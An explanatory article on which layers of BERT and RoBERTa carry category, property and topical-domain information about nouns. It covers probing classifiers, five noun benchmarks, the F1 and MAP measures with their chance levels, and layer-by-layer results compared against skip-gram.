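# Which layers of BERT and RoBERTa carry category information about words

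## What BERT and RoBERTa compute, and how a word gets a vector at each layer

BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks that turn text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Google released BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October 2018. In July 2019, a team at Facebook and the University of Washington released RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained differently. Each network takes in a passage and computes a vector for every word at each of its 12 or 24 layers, so each word in a sentence ends up with 12 or 24 vectors.

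People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train simple classifiers on them. Given a vector for "table", a classifier might decide whether tables are furniture, or whether they are made of wood. If it also gets the answer right for nouns it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry some information about the kind of thing a noun names. Repeating the test on each layer gives an idea of how deep in the network that information is. Published results differ, in good part because studies make their vectors in different ways.

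### Inside a layer

BERT and RoBERTa first split text into word-pieces, units from a fixed vocabulary that contains common words whole and rarer ones only as fragments. The vocabulary in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000 pieces. "Bananas" is a single piece. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "glutamate", which is split into "g", "lu", "tama" and "te". None of these pieces relates to biology, and the network has to build the word's meaning from them.

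During training, the network learns one vector for each piece in the vocabulary. This vector, called the input embedding, is the same in every sentence, so all the senses of a word share it. Zhao and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of BERT's input embedding for "suit" include "suited", "lawsuit" and "slacks". BERT adds two more vectors to the input embedding, one for the piece's position in the text and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. The sum goes into the first layer.

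A layer here means one transformer block, and a block has two parts. Self-attention mixes information between positions. For each piece the block multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions j, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

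attention output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of a query vector. Several sets of matrices, known as heads, do this in parallel. The weights run over both sides of the word, so in a sentence about banoffee pie the vector for "bananas" can draw on "pie" to its left and on "cream" to its right.

The feed-forward part then works on each position alone: it expands the vector to four times its length, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks it back. After each part the block adds the result to what came in (the residual connection) and rescales the sum (layer normalisation). With x for the incoming vectors and h for the outgoing ones, the whole block is

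a = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))
h = LayerNorm(a + FeedForward(a))

Each block adds to a word's vector instead of replacing it, so traces of the input embedding can survive many layers up, and a word's vectors in neighbouring layers tend to be similar. All layers produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, so researchers can average across them.

### Training, and where RoBERTa departs from BERT

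BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the word-pieces in each text at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stays the same. The network must then predict the original piece from the last layer's vector at that position. Because nothing marks which visible words are genuine, it has to keep a usable context-dependent vector for all of them. The training includes no category labels, such as "fruit" for "banana", so any category information in the vectors is a by-product of predicting words.

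BERT was also trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction, in which it had to decide whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped this task in *RoBERTa*, a replication study, after finding that performance on standard language tasks stayed level or rose slightly without it. Their main conclusion was that BERT's training had stopped far too early. They kept the architecture of the larger BERT and changed most of the rest.

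| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 340 million | 355 million |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 pieces | 30,000 pieces | 50,000 pieces |
| Training text | 16 GB | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Next-sentence prediction | yes | yes | no |

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. RoBERTa was trained on the same kinds of text plus news, web pages and stories, and on about sixteen times as many sequences. For RoBERTa, new masks were generated each time a text was used, while BERT's training used ten copies of the data that had been masked beforehand.

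The choice of vocabulary affects layer 0. Most of the layer studies use "uncased" BERT, which converts text to lower case, so "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit start from the same input embedding. RoBERTa's vocabulary is built up from bytes and leaves the text unchanged, including capitals. The same noun can therefore match different vocabulary pieces depending on how it is written, and each piece has its own input embedding. Because the two models differ in so many ways, a difference between their layers can rarely be traced to a single cause.

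### From a noun to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "banana" at layer 8 of BERT-large. Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, provide a typical recipe. They took sentences of at most 64 words from the English Wikipedia, up to 500 for each noun, and left out nouns with fewer than ten. In its plain form the procedure then runs like this:

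1. Cut one sentence into word-pieces and run the model on it.
2. Take the layer-8 vector at the position of the noun. If the noun has several pieces, average their vectors.
3. Do the same for the other sentences, and average the results.

Step 2 gives a mention vector, the vector for a word in one sentence at a stated layer. Step 3 gives a word vector, a single vector for the word in general. For a noun with 500 sentences, BERT-large produces 12,000 mention vectors, which are averaged into 24 word vectors, one per layer. Fewer sentences may be enough. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared averages over 10 and 100 sentences and found that using 100 was consistently but only slightly better.

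Mention vectors suit questions about a word in a particular sentence, while word vectors suit questions about the word in general. The mention vector of "Apple" in a sentence about share prices should differ from its mention vector in a sentence about juice, and Zhao and colleagues test this with a category label on each mention. One of their examples is "airheads", which is a candy in some Wikipedia sentences and a film in others. A word vector averages these uses together. This does little harm when the label applies to the word in general, as in "bananas are edible", and most of the noun benchmarks use labels of this kind. Still, the average depends on which sentences went into it. One of the Wikipedia sentences for "banana" defines the banana equivalent dose, an informal measure of radiation exposure, and it contributes as much as a sentence about fruit does. Li and colleagues also made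 a version in which the mask symbol replaces the noun before the model runs, so that the vector reflects only the surrounding sentence, and this change affects the results a great deal.

### Probes and layer profiles

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a label from a model's vectors. They keep the model frozen so that this training can't change the vectors to fit the task, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

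Li and colleagues used one of the simplest probes, a linear support vector machine, and trained a separate one for each property or category. For "edible", the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b such that w · v + b is positive for the word vectors v of edible things and negative for the rest. The researchers then test it on other nouns. Zhao and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which can learn curved boundaries and so detect patterns that a linear probe misses. A good score from either probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that BERT uses it.

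Training a new probe on each layer and plotting its score against depth gives a layer profile. BERT-large needs 24 probes per category, each using vectors from a single layer. Some studies plot a different curve that is easily confused with this one, where the point for layer 8 represents the average of all layers up to the eighth. That curve can keep rising after the scores for single layers have started to fall.

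Papers number the layers differently. From here on, layer 0 is the input embedding, layer 1 is the output of the first block, and layer 12 or 24 is the top, depending on the model's size. Vulić and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues also count this way. Zhao and colleagues call the first block layer 0 and the top of BERT-base layer 11, and list the input embeddings separately as BERTw. When they report a large gain "going up to layer 1 from layer 0", they mean the step from the first block to the second. A reader used to the other convention could mistake this for the step from the input embeddings, which carry no context, to the first block. The same layer number also marks a different relative height in each model size, since layer 12 is the top of BERT-base and the middle of BERT-large. Tenney and colleagues found that the layers that mattered for a given task were at roughly the same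 relative height in both.

### The pipeline picture of 2019

Two papers from 2019 shaped what researchers expect such measurements to show. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues ran eight labelling tasks on BERT-large. They let each probe learn its own weighted mix of layers and measured how much the score improved with each further layer. Parts of speech came first in the layer order, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The "pipeline" in the title refers to older language software, which ran its processing steps in much the same order. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes for ten sentence properties on each layer of BERT-base and summarised the results as surface features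 in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

The scores behind that summary only partly fit it. Accuracy at predicting sentence length, a surface feature, does peak at layer 3, at 96.2%, and drops to 69.5% by layer 12. But accuracy for the number of the subject (singular or plural), which Jawahar and colleagues count as semantic, peaks at layer 6, while accuracy on a test of word order, which they count as syntactic, peaks at layer 9. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both studies and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". A method without trained classifiers does give some support for the rough order. Bai Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, measured how unusual each layer's vectors were for sentences with something wrong in them,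 and found that grammatical errors stood out at lower layers than errors of meaning. Researchers still disagree about how far to accept the layered account. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) presents it as established, whereas according to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), this kind of layer-by-layer work has largely fallen out of use because its methods could not disentangle their results.

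Even if the picture were entirely right, it would not show at which layer "banana" becomes recognisable as a fruit. The semantic tasks of Jawahar and colleagues concern whole sentences, such as identifying the tense of the main clause or detecting whether two clauses have been swapped. The closest test of category in either paper is entity labelling, where the probe of Tenney and colleagues had to distinguish people, places and organisations. The probe resolved many cases at layer 1, but a long tail of harder ones took more layers. In one of these, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", and the probe's answer changes from the city to the team as it is given more layers. Labelling "toronto" correctly depends on the rest of the sentence, but a banana is a fruit in any sentence, so the input embedding could hold that information before the first block runs.

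Categories are a matter of meaning, so the 2019 results suggest that the higher layers carry them. But categories are also a stable property of the word, and Vulić and colleagues reasoned that general knowledge about a word might sit in the lower layers, since the higher layers adapt its vector to the context. Neither 2019 paper can settle the question, because neither tested what kinds of things nouns name.

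## What counts as category knowledge, and how it is scored

A banana is edible, it is a fruit, and it belongs to the subject of food. Each statement groups bananas with a different set of things, and a model's vectors might carry one grouping but not another. Li and colleagues test three types of label. A commonsense property is an attribute that many kinds of thing share, such as being edible or dangerous. A taxonomic category is what a thing is a kind of, as a banana is a kind of fruit. A topical domain is a subject area that people associate with a word, such as music or medicine.

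A word's category, properties and topical domain can each group it with different words. Tables belong to the same category as steel filing cabinets, furniture, but many tables share a property with pencils, being made of wood. "Table" may have no topical domain, because tables turn up in texts on every subject. "Football" shares the domain of sport with "goalkeeper" and "stadium", but football is a game, a goalkeeper is a person and a stadium is a building. A classifier could identify all three as sports words and still fail to distinguish games from athletes.

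Properties and categories are harder to separate. X-McRae, a benchmark for commonsense properties, includes "is an animal", "is a tool" and "is a toy" among its 50 properties. Psychologists who collect lists of properties usually keep the two apart. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) leaves answers like "is a bird" out of its analysis, because the field does not normally regard them as true semantic features. In *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026), 100 people named each pictured object, gave its category, and then separately listed three features. *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022), by contrast, treats "fruit" as a property of bananas, just like "sweet",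 because the name of a narrow enough category often contains an attribute, as in "vitamin C rich food" for strawberries.

### Five sets of labelled nouns

Li and colleagues use five benchmarks, which differ in size and in who decided on the labels.

| Benchmark | Type of label | Nouns | Classes | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | Commonsense property | 513 | 50 | Crowd workers, judging every pair |
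| CSLB | Commonsense property | 635 | 395 | Participants, listing what came to mind |
| Morrow | Taxonomic category | 888 | 13 | Psychologists |
| WordNet supersenses | Taxonomic category | 18,200 | 25 | Lexicographers |
| BabelNet domains | Topical domain | 12,477 | 28 | A program |

X-McRae comes from *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019). Forbes and colleagues started with the properties that people named for everyday things in a 2005 study by Ken McRae and others. They added objects from an image dataset, merged near-duplicates such as the many species of bird, and dropped ambiguous words like "bat". Three crowd workers then judged each of the 25,700 pairs of object and property ("Is an accordion usually shiny?"), and the researchers kept the answers on which at least two agreed. X-McRae is therefore the only one of the five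 benchmarks in which a negative label means that people considered the property and rejected it. Even so, an expert who labelled 50 random test pairs reached an F1 score (defined below) of only 0.67 against the crowd's answers, so we shouldn't expect a classifier to get near 1.

For the CSLB norms, Devereux and colleagues showed each noun to 30 people, asked for at least five properties, and kept those that at least two people gave. For "turtle", 23 people mentioned the shell and two mentioned the head. A property can easily be true of a noun but missing from the norms because nobody thought it worth writing down. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, repeat the McRae collection's example that hardly anyone would describe a dog as "larger than a pencil", though anyone could confirm it. Li and colleagues kept the 395 properties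 listed for at least ten nouns each. They mention no other filter, and the released norms still contain answers that Devereux and colleagues tagged as taxonomic, so some of the 395 may be categories.

The Morrow benchmark takes its nouns from a 2005 study by Lorna Morrow and Frances Duffy of how healthy ageing affects people's concepts of categories. Its 13 classes are everyday ones, such as animals, fruits, furniture and instruments. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, has much coarser categories called supersenses. Furniture and musical instruments, for example, both fall under "artifact". *Supersense Tagging of Unknown Nouns using Semantic Similarity* (Curran, 2005) describes supersenses as 26 categories that WordNet's lexicographers used to organise their entries. *Supersense Tagging of Unknown Nouns in WordNet* (Ciaramita and Johnson, 2003) introduced the task of sorting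 nouns into these categories with software. Li and colleagues use 25 of the 26 supersenses.

BabelNet combines WordNet with Wikipedia and other sources, and has far too many entries to label by hand. In *BabelDomains*, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017) took 32 subject headings from Wikipedia's list of featured articles and wrote a program to assign them to entries. The program compares the words typical of an entry with those typical of the featured articles under each heading, and labels the entry only if the best match is strong enough. For "rifle", the best match is warfare, followed by engineering. Further steps spread and correct the labels through links between entries. Some of these are "is a kind of" links, so the topic labels also reflect taxonomy to a small extent. Camacho-Collados and Navigli give the example of Microsoft, which is labelled business because it is a company, though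 computing would arguably suit it better.

The labels had a measured precision of 82% on a WordNet sample and 85% on a BabelNet sample, so roughly one in six is wrong. Many of the errors are near misses, such as "entitlement" under business instead of law. This benchmark would mark a classifier wrong for correctly putting "entitlement" under law.

### What the classifiers learn from

The test represents each noun as a single word vector and uses one linear support vector machine per class, so CSLB alone requires 395 classifiers for each set of vectors. For all benchmarks except X-McRae, Li and colleagues randomly split the true members of each class into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

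A CSLB property must have at least ten nouns. With exactly ten, six are positives for training, alongside 12 negatives (two per positive) chosen at random from the nouns in BERT's vocabulary. Two more are used for tuning. The last two are the test positives, which the classifier must distinguish from ten negatives (five per positive). These test negatives are nouns from the benchmark's other classes that don't also have the target label.

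Eighteen nouns is very little training data. A BERT-large vector has 1,024 numbers, and with so many dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 18 nouns, whatever their labels. Success on the training nouns is therefore not evidence that the vectors carry category information, so only results on the test nouns count.

The negatives are a weak point. CSLB doesn't record any, so they are randomly chosen nouns. Some of these will have the property, and a classifier that correctly labels them as having it is marked wrong. Gajbhiye and colleagues also sample negatives for CSLB and accept the same flaw, on the grounds that it still allows a fair comparison between models. The training and test negatives are also drawn from different sets of words. If the training negatives for "made of wood" include words like "year" and "president", the classifier can do well in training by recognising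 physical objects in general. That doesn't work in the test, where most of the negatives are physical objects too. Both problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between layers, because every layer is given the same kind of test.

X-McRae avoids most of this because it comes with a fixed split of 411 training and 103 test nouns, and with true negatives for every property. Li and colleagues only had to set aside a fifth of the training nouns for tuning.

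Tuning means choosing the settings that work best on the nouns reserved for it. One setting, C, controls how heavily the support vector machine penalises mistakes in training. Li and colleagues tried four values of C from 0.1 to 100. They also list γ, which has no effect on a linear machine, so either γ did nothing or some of the boundaries were not linear.

### F1 and mean average precision

The classifier accepts a test noun if the number it computes, w · v + b, is positive. Precision is the share of the nouns it accepts that are true members. Recall is the share of the true members that it accepts. F1 combines the two:

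F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the score threshold above which the classifier counts a noun as a class member, whereas mean average precision (MAP) depends only on how the scores rank the nouns. For each class, the test nouns are sorted from highest to lowest score, and precision is calculated over the nouns down to each rank that holds a true member. The average of these values is the class's average precision, and MAP is the mean of the average precisions of all classes in the benchmark, regardless of their size.

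Suppose a class has two true members in the test, and they come out at ranks 1 and 4. At rank 1, one noun out of one is correct. At rank 4, two out of four are. The average precision is

(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

For the same ranking, F1 depends on where the cutoff is placed. It is 0.67 if the cutoff falls just below rank 1, 0.5 below rank 2, 0.4 below rank 3, and 0.67 again below rank 4. Li and colleagues report both F1 and MAP. They added MAP because the right cutoff is hard to find without true negatives, so MAP is the better guide on the four benchmarks that lack them.

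### What guessing would score

A classifier that ignores its input can still score above zero on both measures. With five negatives per positive, accepting every test noun gives a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.29. Tossing a coin for each noun gives an F1 of about 0.25.

For MAP, suppose a classifier has learned nothing and puts the N test nouns of a class in random order. R of them are true members. Any given rank i holds a true member with probability R/N. If it does, each of the i − 1 ranks above it holds another one with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1), so the expected precision at rank i is

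(1/i) × [1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1)]

Multiplying this by R/N, adding up over all N ranks and dividing by R gives the chance level:

E[AP] = (1/N) × [H_N + (R − 1)(N − H_N)/(N − 1)]

where H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general result for lists that stop at rank k, and setting k to N yields this formula.

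*Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that the average precision expected by chance is higher than R/N, the share of true members, which researchers often assume is the chance level. With two true members among five items, the mean average precision over the ten possible orders is 0.593, while R/N is 0.40. The gap shrinks as the list grows, and Bestgen found it to be below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items.

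Most of the noun tests are far smaller than that. For the smallest CSLB classes, R is 2 and N is 12, so H_N is about 3.10 and the chance level is (3.10 + 8.90/11)/12, or about 0.33, which is twice the share of true members. Single results also vary a lot at this size. Of the 66 ways to place two nouns among 12 ranks, 13 give an average precision of 0.5 or more, so a classifier that ranks nouns at random scores that high about one time in five. A score of 0.35 on such a class is therefore almost no evidence of category knowledge. Averaging over 395 classes reduces the random variation but does not lower the chance level.

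The chance level falls towards 1/6 as classes get larger. If the nouns were spread evenly over the classes, it would be about 0.21 for Morrow, 0.18 for BabelNet domains and 0.17 for WordNet supersenses.

X-McRae has no fixed ratio of negatives, and some of its properties apply to far more objects than others. Forbes and colleagues report that the most common property applies to 302 of their 514 objects and the rarest to three, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that all 50 properties have at least ten positives. If the test nouns have the same proportions as the full set, a random order would score about 0.6 on the most common property and 0.15 on a property of median frequency. The median object has eight of the 50 properties, so the average chance level should be around 0.2.

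### The scores of older word vectors

Beating chance is easy even for methods simpler than BERT. Two such methods, Skip-gram (2013) and GloVe (2014), give each word one fixed vector based on which words occur near it in text. Skip-gram learns its vectors by predicting a word's neighbours, and GloVe fits them to counts of how often words occur together. Li and colleagues ran the same test on both, using vectors of 300 numbers trained on the English Wikipedia. The table gives their MAP as percentages next to the approximate chance levels.

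| Benchmark | Chance | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | 20 | 47.7 | 57.7 |
| CSLB | 17–33 | 43.8 | 53.3 |
| Morrow | 21 | 54.4 | 76.6 |
| WordNet supersenses | 17 | 42.4 | 53.2 |
| BabelNet domains | 18 | 33.9 | 45.5 |

Skip-gram beats GloVe on every benchmark, by 22 points on Morrow and by 10 to 12 on the others, so it is the baseline for BERT and RoBERTa. Its score of 76.6 on Morrow is high because you can largely tell whether something is a fruit or a piece of furniture from the words that tend to appear around it. A BERT layer that scored 70 on Morrow would do worse than a method five years older.

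Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable because chance levels can differ. Skip-gram gets almost the same MAP on CSLB and WordNet supersenses, but its score is 36 points above chance on WordNet and possibly as little as 20 points above chance on CSLB.

F1 alone can understate how much category information word vectors carry. GloVe's F1 is 31.8 on both CSLB and BabelNet domains, barely better than the 28.6 for accepting every noun. But its MAP on CSLB is 43.8, well above even the highest chance level for that benchmark. The classifiers ranked many of the right nouns near the top but set the cutoff for accepting them in the wrong place, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect MAP.

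BERT has two advantages over skip-gram in this comparison. BERT-large's vectors are more than three times as long, which gives a linear classifier more features to use, and BERT was trained on books as well as Wikipedia. Either advantage could explain a small lead over skip-gram. If a layer scores below skip-gram despite them, the category is harder to extract from that layer than from vectors based on simple word co-occurrence.

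## How accuracy changes from layer to layer in BERT

Li and colleagues measured BERT-large's accuracy layer by layer on all five benchmarks, with the nouns left visible in their sentences. The table gives the MAP on the test nouns, in per cent, for seven of the 24 layers. For comparison, it also gives the MAP for the input embeddings (layer 0) and skip-gram, neither of which involves a transformer block.

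| Layer | X-McRae | CSLB | Morrow | WordNet | BabelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 54.7 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 68.7 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| 9 | 70.9 | 63.1 | 78.5 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 71.0 | 61.1 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 40.9 |
| 18 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 42.2 |
| 22 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 78.4 | 46.4 | 44.3 |
| 24 | 69.4 | 61.4 | 75.9 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
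| Skip-gram | 57.7 | 53.3 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 45.5 |

### Two peaks with a dip between them

On every benchmark except X-McRae, the score rises until layer 7, 8 or 9, dips around layers 12 to 14, rises to a second peak at layer 21 or 22, and then falls. The two peaks are almost equally high. On Morrow they are 78.5 and 78.4, with a low of 73.3 between them. On WordNet they are 47.1 and 46.4, with a low of 43.7 at layer 12.

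X-McRae's score plateaus instead. It reaches 70.9 at layer 6 and stays between 70.1 and 72.2 for the next 17 layers. The maximum, at layer 18, is only slightly higher than the scores at nearby layers.

These results don't fit either expectation from the earlier studies well. The lowest layers do worst on Morrow and WordNet, but they should do best if they held general knowledge about a word. By layer 9, BERT-large is already within about a point and a half of its best score on every benchmark, so the upper half of the network adds little, whereas it should add a good deal if meaning were represented mainly in the top layers.

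BERT still carries category information in the middle layers, where accuracy dips. Each block works only on the output of the block below, so whatever a classifier can detect at layer 22 was already present at layer 13, somewhere in the vectors for that sentence. At layer 13 it was harder for a linear classifier to pick out from the noun's own vector. Perhaps the word vectors in the middle layers differ mostly in other respects, such as the grammatical roles the nouns tend to have, and a classifier with few training examples relies on those differences instead. Li and colleagues don't discuss the dip, and their scores can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

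### Properties start high and categories climb

The benchmarks differ most at the bottom of the network. From the input embedding to the best layer, MAP rises by 3 points on X-McRae and 7 on CSLB, the two property benchmarks. It rises by 14 points on WordNet, 15 on BabelNet and 24 on Morrow.

On X-McRae, the input embeddings' accuracy above the approximate chance level is already 94% of the best layer's, compared with only 59% on Morrow, 54% on WordNet and 43% on BabelNet. A linear classifier can therefore tell fairly well whether something is edible or made of metal from the vector BERT stores for the word, before the network processes any sentence. The classifier is much better at telling whether something is a fruit or a piece of furniture when it uses vectors from several layers up. The same is true of topical domains, although a word's subject area is very different from its kind.

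On X-McRae, the first block lowers the score from 69.1 to 64.5, and the score doesn't recover until layer 5. It is 69.4 at the top of the network, so the 24 blocks together barely change the score on this benchmark.

However, part of the contrast may come from the design of the test. On every benchmark except X-McRae, the training negatives are nouns from BERT's vocabulary, so each is a single word-piece, while the positives include words that BERT splits. At layer 0, the vector of a split word is an average of several embeddings, which tends to be shorter than a single embedding, whatever the word means. A classifier can therefore do well in training by labeling split words as positive. This doesn't help in the test, where the negatives include split words too.

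This weakness should affect WordNet and BabelNet the most. BERT's 30,000 pieces also cover verbs, names and fragments, so many of the 18,200 WordNet nouns must be split. Higher layers, which combine the pieces and add context, may reduce the difference between split and whole words. In that case, some of the rise in accuracy on these benchmarks would reflect better handling of rare words rather than more category information.

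CSLB helps separate the two explanations because it has property labels, like X-McRae, but sampled negatives, like the others. Its gain of 7 points falls between the 3 of X-McRae and the 14 to 24 of the rest, as you'd expect if both the kind of label and the choice of negatives mattered. But CSLB also has far smaller classes, so this is weak evidence about how much each factor contributes.

### Skip-gram is still ahead on WordNet

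Whether BERT-large is more accurate than skip-gram depends on the benchmark. On the property benchmarks, the input embeddings and every layer of BERT-large beat skip-gram. On Morrow, 11 of the 24 layers beat it, by at most 1.9 points. On BabelNet, no layer does, though layer 22 comes within 1.2 points.

On WordNet, a linear classifier sorts a large and varied set of nouns into 25 broad categories. It scores 53.2 with skip-gram, a simple co-occurrence vector from 2013, and 47.1 with layer 9, the best single layer of BERT-large. The first five layers score below GloVe's 42.4.

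When Li and colleagues replaced the nouns with the mask symbol, BERT's last layer scored 66.5 on WordNet. This suggests that BERT can pick up the categories and that the low scores must have something to do with the visible word. Skip-gram also avoids the problem with split words because it has a vector for each whole word.

### How much the small differences mean

After the initial climb, the scores for single layers are close together. Among layers 7 to 24, the best and worst layers differ by 2.5 points on CSLB, 2.8 on X-McRae, 3.6 on BabelNet, 4.6 on WordNet and 5.2 on Morrow. Li and colleagues report no error bars, so there is no direct way to tell which of these differences would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

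Their paper accidentally reports the same configuration twice. In the main results table, the row for the last layer of BERT-large without masking should be identical to layer 24 in the layer-by-layer table, but the two rows differ on all five benchmarks.

| MAP for the last layer | X-McRae | CSLB | Morrow | WordNet | BabelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 70.8 | 60.8 | 73.0 | 45.6 | 38.7 |
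| Layer table | 69.4 | 61.4 | 75.9 | 42.5 | 41.0 |

The two tables' last-layer accuracy figures for BERT differ by 2.1 points on average, and the largest difference is 3.1 points, on WordNet. The F1 figures on Morrow differ by 9.5 points (56.2 and 65.7). The paper doesn't explain these differences. The RoBERTa figures match exactly, so the two tables don't seem to define the last layer differently. The BERT figures probably come from two separate runs, with different samples of sentences, negatives or both.

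If so, a gap of about two points between two layers could be due to chance. The size of the fall at the top of the network, for example, depends on which table the last-layer score comes from. In the layer table, the WordNet score drops by 3.9 points from layer 22 to layer 24. With the last-layer score from the main table, it would drop by only 0.8, and the X-McRae score would rise slightly. On CSLB, Morrow and BabelNet, the last layer does worse than layer 22 whichever figure is used. The comparison of the input embeddings with layer 1 is also less certain, because the score for the input embeddings comes from the main table, not the layer table.

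The evidence for the dip in the middle layers is stronger. The dip is small, but it appears at about the same depth on four benchmarks, and again on the nouns that Li and colleagues set aside for tuning. On Morrow's tuning nouns, for instance, MAP falls from 74.7 at layer 9 to 70.3 at layer 13 and recovers to 73.5 at layer 22. A chance effect of the test nouns wouldn't repeat like this. However, the tuning and test scores aren't independent, because they share the same training nouns and word vectors.

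Naming a single best layer is much harder. Someone who wants to use BERT's vectors can't pick the layer by its test score, because the highest of 24 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. The proper method is to choose the layer using the tuning nouns and then report its test score.

| Benchmark | Layer chosen on tuning nouns | Its test MAP | Best layer in the test | Its test MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
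| X-McRae | 22 | 70.4 | 18 | 72.2 |
| CSLB | 6 | 62.7 | 7 and 21 | 63.5 |
| Morrow | 9 | 78.5 | 9 | 78.5 |
| WordNet | 8 | 46.7 | 9 | 47.1 |
| BabelNet | 8 | 43.4 | 22 | 44.3 |

The two methods give the same best layer only on Morrow. On BabelNet, accuracy is highest at the first peak for the tuning nouns and at the second for the test nouns, because the two peaks are nearly equal in both sets. Choosing the less accurate layer lowers MAP by only 1.8 points at most.

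The loss can be much larger with F1. Layer 6 has the best F1 on Morrow's tuning nouns, but it scores 58.5 in the test, while layer 21 scores 67.5. Morrow has only 13 classes, so a badly placed cutoff in one or two of them can noticeably change the average. Li and colleagues conclude that layers 8 to 10 are often best. This fairly describes where the first peak lies, but the second peak is about as good.

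### BERT-base and 34 classes

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger test on BERT-base. They took their labels from Wiki-PSE, a version of the English Wikipedia in which each marked word is labeled with one of 34 semantic classes, such as person, location, food or disease. They score combinations of a word and a class, like "airheads" as food, with 62,184 combinations for training and 77,706 for testing. Each combination has up to 100 sentences.

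BERT was probed in two ways. In the first, the classifier takes a single mention vector and predicts the class that the word has in the sentence it came from. A combination of word and class counts as correct if the classifier gets at least half of its sentences right. In the second, the classifier takes a word vector and predicts every class that the word can have. Both are scored by F1, calculated over all decisions together.

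| Layer | Mention vectors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| 11 | 0.830 | 0.808 |
| 12 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

With mention vectors, the score rises at every layer, but by less and less. The first six layers account for 71% of the rise from layer 1 to layer 12, and the last two steps add 0.002 and 0.001. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the top two layers mainly serve the training task, predicting masked words, and add little to the interpretation of the word in its context. However, the score could miss some changes, because it stays the same when a classifier improves from 60% to 90% accuracy on a word's sentences.

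The word vectors improve less because they start much higher. The input embeddings score 0.652, and the first block adds 0.092, more than half of the total gain. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to position information and to self-attention, which lets the pieces of a split word combine. Averaging probably contributes too. Each layer-1 vector already contains some information about the surrounding words, so an average over many sentences reflects the contexts in which the word usually appears, much as a skip-gram vector does.

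A skip-gram model trained on the same Wikipedia text scores 0.787, about the same as layer 6 and only two points below the best BERT layer. BERT does better than skip-gram here but not on the WordNet benchmark, possibly because the probe here isn't linear and was trained on tens of thousands of examples.

A classifier given random vectors scores 0.267, which shows how well it can do from class frequencies alone. Such baselines have since become more common. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score for random vectors from every result it reports. This changes little in a layer profile, because it lowers every layer's score by the same amount.

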